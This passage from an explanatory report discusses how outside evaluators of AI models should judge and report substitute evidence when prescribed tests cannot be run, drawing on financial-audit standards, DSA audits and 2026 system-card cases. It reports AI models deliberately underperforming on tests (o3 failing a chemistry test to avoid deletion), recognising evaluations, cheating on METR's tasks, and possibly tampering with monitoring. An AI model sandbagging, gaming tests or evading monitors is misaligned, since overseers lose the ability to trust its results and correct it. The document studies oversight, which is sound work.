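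McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of its public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then writes a statement for the report. This way, readers don't have to trust the developer alone. An outside evaluator could similarly publish a summary and deposit the full record with the third party. The statement would be most useful if the third party confirmed that it had read the whole record and that the summary left out nothing that would change the conclusion.

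Hazardous details are mostly in the questions, answers and prompts. The fact that a prescribed test did not run is rarely hazardous, so it belongs in the summary. Attackers learn very little from being told that an evaluator could not get the helpful-only version, since they cannot get it either. Announcing the gap could still attract malicious users to the model. McCaslin and colleagues recognise this kind of danger, and allow developers to withhold other details on the same terms if publishing them would be against the public interest. A working method for bypassing the refusals would help attackers, so the evaluator should report it privately to the developer first.

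Developers may also want to keep the refusal itself confidential for commercial reasons, which would remove the most important fact from the summary. The publication terms that the two sides settle beforehand should therefore also let the evaluator state which requirements it could not meet and, in general terms, why. The developer's trade secrets and the names of its staff can stay in the restricted record.

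Who holds that record also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators and developers agree in advance on how to store, review and delete the evaluator's notes, or place them in escrow with a neutral party. It warns that the assessment could lose credibility if the developer has too much control over these records. If the only copy of the specimen record were on the developer's servers, the evaluator could not prove in a later dispute that it had asked for the helpful-only model four times.

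The evaluator can also publish a hash of the full record with the summary. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but a regulator that later obtains the record can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file.

Evaluators have not agreed on a common format for documenting any of this. UK AISI, in its account of a discussion among evaluators, lists as open questions what to share about concerning capabilities and how flexible report templates should be. A fixed template would make evaluations easier to compare, but tests vary so widely that many fields would often be irrelevant. A field for prescribed tests that were not run would still be worth requiring, because an evaluator who ran every test could write "none".

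## How is substitute evidence judged adequate?

An evaluator can document every weakness of a substitute test and still not know whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Financial auditors must base their opinions on "sufficient appropriate" evidence. In ISA 200, IFAC defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality (relevance and reliability). Auditors need more evidence when the accounts are more likely to be wrong, and the amount also depends on the quality of the evidence. They aim for reasonable assurance, which is high confidence but not certainty, because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

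### Relevance and reliability

In an AI evaluation, a substitute is relevant if it addresses the same question as the prescribed test and concerns the model people actually use. Its reliability depends on how often it would miss a danger and who controlled the evidence. The table applies these criteria to four substitutes for the chemistry and biology test.

| Substitute | Same question? | How it could miss the danger | Who controls the evidence | Deployed version? |
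|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions put to the public model | Partly | The model refuses or underperforms | Evaluator | Yes |
| Prediction from earlier models | Yes, indirectly | The new model breaks the pattern | Evaluator | Only for the common test |
| Developer's statement about an internal test | Yes, if the internal test was similar | Weak elicitation, or a false statement | Developer | Evaluator cannot tell |
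| Helpful-only model tested at the developer's office | Yes | The model underperforms on purpose | Both | Related version, on the developer's word |

Evaluators can test a related version of the model if they have good reason to think that what they learn from it also applies to the deployed version, since the prescribed test does not use the deployed version either.

### What a clean result leaves open

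An example with invented rates illustrates how much a weaker test matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that the model exceeds the danger level. Suppose also that the prescribed test detects 90% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would miss 20 of the dangerous models (false negatives) and clear 720 of the safe ones. A model with a clean result therefore has a 20 in 740 chance of being dangerous, or 2.7%.

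A substitute that detects only half of the dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would miss 100 of them and clear the same 720 safe ones. A clean result then leaves a 12% chance of danger. In general,

chance of danger after a clean result = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)),

where *p* is the chance before the test, *m* is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and *f* is the share of safe models that trigger a false alarm.

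If the evaluator runs several substitutes and their errors are independent, each clean result lowers the chance further.

| Clean results | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Prescribed test | 2.7% |
| One substitute | 12% |
| Two independent substitutes | 7% |
| Three independent substitutes | 4% |
| Four independent substitutes | 2.3% |

It therefore takes about four substitutes to match the prescribed test. But with four tests, a safe model has a 34% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and the evaluator has to investigate each alarm.

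The answer also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the initial chance of danger was 5%, one clean result from a substitute lowers it to 2.8%. A clean result on the prescribed test reaches about the same level from a starting estimate of 20%. If the initial chance was 50%, one clean result from the substitute lowers it to 36%.

Evaluators rarely know a substitute's detection rate. They can estimate it by trying the substitute on models they already know to be dangerous, but there may be few of these. If the substitute catches five out of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If evaluators initially put the chance of danger at 20%, the chance after a clean result would be between about 5% and 18%.

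The same formula shows why it matters who controls the evidence. If developers would issue a reassuring statement for 95% of safe models and, through carelessness or dishonesty, for 80% of dangerous ones, such a statement would lower the chance of danger only from 20% to 17%.

### Tests that share a blind spot

Substitutes often fail for the same reason. Suppose half of the dangerous models underperform whenever they recognise a test, so that every substitute gives them the same results as a safe model. Each substitute detects 90% of the other dangerous models, so its overall detection rate is still 50%, and one clean result still leaves a 12% chance of danger. But four clean results leave an 11% chance, and further tests of this kind cannot reduce it below 11%.

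Models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The note gave it an unusually clear reason to underperform, so the experiment does not show how often models do this in ordinary tests.

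In the chemistry and biology example, putting the expert questions to the public model and predicting its score from earlier models both depend on the public model's answers, so deliberate underperformance would distort both. The evaluator would learn more from a second method with a different weakness. For example, fine-tuning could recover knowledge that the model was withholding, and records of the training data could show whether the developer had removed the subject from it.

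### When a bad result is enough

A positive result can be more conclusive than a clean one because evaluators can check the answers that caused it, whereas a clean result gives them no dangerous answer to examine. With the invented rates, an alarm from one substitute test raises the chance of danger from 20% to 56%. Specialists can then read the answers that caused the alarm. If they rule out nine in ten of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, an alarm that passes their review raises the chance to 93%.

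The plan in the example sets the danger level at 50% correct. If the public model had answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly, its score would exceed that level whatever it did with the other 30. The evaluator could report this without the helpful-only model, once it had ruled out leaked answers.

### Equivalent, or good enough?

A substitute is equivalent to the prescribed test if it detects dangerous models as often and raises no more false alarms. It is adequate if it leaves little enough uncertainty to make the decision. Financial auditors need only adequacy, since *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* accepts other procedures that provide sufficient appropriate evidence.

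Suppose a regulator will allow a general release if the chance of danger is below 5%. Three independent substitutes with clean results would be adequate, although none is equivalent to the prescribed test. A company that plans to give the model to 50 vetted employees might accept a 15% chance, and then one substitute would be enough. If the limit were 1%, even a clean result on the prescribed test would be inadequate.

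Whoever relies on the result should set the limit before seeing it. Otherwise, a developer with a 12% result could argue that 15% had always been reasonable.

### AI Assurance Levels

Most evaluators cannot put a credible percentage on their conclusions, so some researchers have proposed describing confidence in levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The separate AL1 to AL3 scale described earlier grades the access an evaluator receives, and that access is one requirement for reaching an AAL.

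| Level | Access and time | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; filters on or off; written reasoning and token probabilities; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
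| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; every safeguard removable; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Cherry-picked results; careless practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
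| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits.

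The chemistry and biology test fits within AAL-1, which includes access to several versions of the model with the filters off. An evaluator with only the public interface has less access than AAL-1 requires, so it should not describe its work as limited assurance merely because the work took several weeks.

A higher level would not automatically fill the gap either, because the levels concern the whole audit. An auditor could interview dozens of employees and inspect years of records without anyone putting the expert questions to a helpful-only model. Brundage and colleagues warn about a related mistake, which they call an abstraction error, where an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For instance, it might test the best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal model, or test a configuration that the company changes the following week.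 They want auditors to list the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

### Finding the gap in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence, so a reader can see which claims depend on a missing test.

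Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has much the same form. It argues that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage, and builds the argument from four claims. The first concerns what to expect from earlier models and from the training process. METR (2026) reproduces the other three in its review:

- Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
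- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
- The model has limited ability to reason in ways people cannot follow or to carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, the assessment's failure to find any would be little evidence that it had none. Losing the only good test of that ability would therefore weaken the argument more than losing one of several tests for the goals themselves. The claim about planning and safeguards would still provide some protection.

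In the chemistry and biology example, a developer could argue for release in two ways. It could claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon, in which case the missing test is essential. Or it could assume the model has that knowledge and claim that safeguards will keep users from getting it, and that security will prevent anyone from stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. The missing test then matters much less, and attacking the safeguards is a better use of the evaluator's time. However, an evaluator's failure to break the safeguards does not prove that a more determined attacker would also fail.

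OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses both approaches. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol and the two smaller models in its family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relies on safeguards to reduce the danger. But it concludes that none of the three reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. That conclusion depends on what the models cannot do, so a failed capability measurement matters more for self-improvement than for the other categories.

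### Possible conclusions

Once evaluators know where the gap is, they have to choose a form of conclusion. ISA 705 offers models for most situations.

| Conclusion | When an auditor uses it | Equivalent in the chemistry and biology example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and appropriate, and reveals no material error | The model is below the danger level |
| Qualified | Missing evidence could matter, but its possible effects are confined | The model is below the danger level, except possibly on viruses, a subject it refused to discuss |
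| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could matter, and its possible effects are pervasive | The evaluator gives no conclusion on the model's knowledge |
| Withdrawal | Management imposes a limit with possibly pervasive effects, and the auditor can lawfully and practicably leave | The evaluator ends the engagement |

Auditors can also issue an adverse opinion when they find that accounts are seriously wrong throughout. The AI equivalent would be a finding that the model exceeds the danger level.

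The choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer depends on whether the effects on the accounts are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they are not confined to particular items, represent or could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to readers' understanding. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps this definition.

In the example, the public model refused 60 of the 100 questions, so its score could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%. Because that range includes scores on both sides of the danger level, a disclaimer is appropriate. If the model had refused only five questions and answered 30 correctly, its score could not exceed 35% even if it knew all five answers. The evaluator could then give an unqualified conclusion, provided there was good evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming. A qualified conclusion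 is appropriate when readers can separate the gap from the rest of the results, as with a single subject, and the gap could not reverse the main finding.

Auditors who lack evidence must also write "except for the possible effects of" the matter in question, not "subject to", which is not clear or forceful enough under the standard. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must say only that it was engaged to audit the accounts, instead of the usual statement that it has audited them. By the same reasoning, a developer should not claim that outside evaluators tested its model for biological risk if those evaluators disclaimed an opinion.

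An auditor who issues a disclaimer must still report other problems. If the public model gave one detailed and dangerous answer, the evaluator would have to report it, even without giving a conclusion about the model's overall knowledge.

Withdrawing can put pressure on a developer, but an evaluator who leaves silently does not tell the public the most useful fact, that the developer prevented the test. Evaluators would do better to follow ISA 705, which allows an auditor who has nearly finished to complete as much of the audit as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain the limit in the report, and then withdraw.

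### Explaining what was not audited

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to the text of the article in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor who could not examine something, or could not reach an opinion, must explain the circumstances and the reasons.

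The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach reasonable assurance in these audits. The platform must give them the necessary access and must not interfere in their choice of tests. The recitals add that the comments in a "positive with comments" conclusion should not concern compliance itself. An auditor who could not establish whether a platform complied should therefore not give a positive conclusion with a comment about the missing evidence.

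Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the first audit reports, which 19 providers published at the end of 2024. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG left out six in its audit of TikTok. EY explained that it could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence because the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant contrary evidence. Yet EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on the audit.

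Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate. Nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it, and an independent audit would be especially useful for those provisions. FTI Consulting continued its audit of X despite a similar investigation, and reported seeing no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. EY's caution is understandable, because an auditor could embarrass itself by approving something that the Commission later condemns. But FTI's work suggests that an auditor can allow for that risk by testing more thoroughly.

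The auditors explained the gaps in their audits, as Article 37 requires, but readers still did not learn whether the platforms complied with the omitted provisions. AI evaluators could easily come to rely on similar disclaimers, because almost any model might have undiscovered abilities. A disclaimer should therefore identify the missing evidence and explain why the available substitutes could not make up for it.

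### Two AI reports without a firm result

Evaluators already publish conclusions that resemble auditors' disclaimers and qualified opinions, although they do not use those terms. In two prominent cases from 2026, the developer had not simply refused access.

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Anthropic's system card for the model includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not give a formal assessment, which would have required the further experiments mentioned earlier, and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

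This is close to a disclaimer, and the probability formula supports it. If a misaligned model that recognises a test behaves as well as an aligned one, good behaviour in the test should not change the evaluator's estimate. Limited time was part of the problem, but even unlimited access to the same tests would not have made the model's behaviour in them more informative.

The system card also reports that AISI saw no research sabotage when it tested the same model on its own tasks. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, but when AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time. AISI warned that the model might sabotage research only in extremely rare cases, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the tests.

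AISI could report a result where Apollo did not because AISI made a narrower claim. Reporting no instances of research sabotage on the tested tasks requires much less evidence than formally assessing a model's alignment. Interpreting AISI's result as "the model does not sabotage research" would ignore its limitations.

In June 2026, METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. But because the model cheated, METR still ended up with the three conflicting time-horizon estimates described earlier, from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. It did not pick one or average them.

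METR could not measure Sol's time horizon, but it thought other evidence was enough to judge whether the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the threshold. This evidence seems to have been an adequate substitute for the time horizon measurement, though not an equivalent one.

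That evidence is weakened by OpenAI having supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is least informative about a model that departs from it. METR also concluded only that Sol was below "Critical". This does not confirm OpenAI's claim, published two weeks later, that Sol was below "High", which is a lower threshold.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

When the evidence falls short, someone has to decide whether to restrict the model until the test can be run or release it and accept the stated uncertainty. Critics of the Opus 4.6 release thought Anthropic gave too little weight to Apollo's failure to reach a result. The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that this failure should have been "a flashing alarm" rather than a procedural footnote.

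In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but warned that its process was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5. The first part of his review, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests a stricter rule for capabilities, which is that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the model has it or get better tests.

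The disagreement is partly about how much harm a release or a delay would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause an average harm *H*, that waiting would cause a harm *D*, and that the delay would settle whether the model is dangerous. Waiting then does less harm on average if the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than *D*/*H*. After one clean substitute, that chance is still 12%, so waiting is better if *H* is more than about eight times *D*. After a clean prescribed test, the chance is 2.7%, and *H* would have to be more than about 37 times *D*.

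*H* is the average harm from releasing a dangerous model. The harm from a successful attack with a biological weapon would far exceed both ratios, but most such releases might lead to no attack, because safeguards work or because knowledge alone is not enough to build a weapon. People who agree on the test results can still disagree about release if they view the safeguards differently.

Whether substitute evidence is adequate also depends on who could provide the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite ISA 705 and its US counterpart as precedents. ISA 705 is milder. A limit imposed by management can affect the auditor's view of the fraud risk, but the standard contains no instruction to assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

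There is still a good argument for placing the burden on a developer that withholds a model it already has, because only the developer can end the uncertainty, and it can do so with little effort. If the developer in the chemistry and biology example has a real security concern, it can offer a supervised test at its own office. A developer that also refuses this has little ground for asking others to accept the risk.

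The argument is weaker when nobody has a test that works. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments for Opus 4.6, and a rule against release until they succeeded might have delayed the model indefinitely. But a rule that always allowed release despite such uncertainty would favour models that are good at recognising tests, since the evaluators' failure would not delay their release.

A limited release is possible in both situations. The developer could offer the model only to vetted customers, or keep it from answering advanced biology questions, until an evaluator has run the missing test or a better one. Similarly, O'Brien recommends stronger monitoring and safeguards after release because tests before release have become less reliable. Evaluators usually cannot impose limits on release, but a regulator or customer can make them a condition of accepting a disclaimer. In the chemistry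 and biology example, the developer could have the limits lifted within weeks if it supplied the helpful-only model and the model passed.
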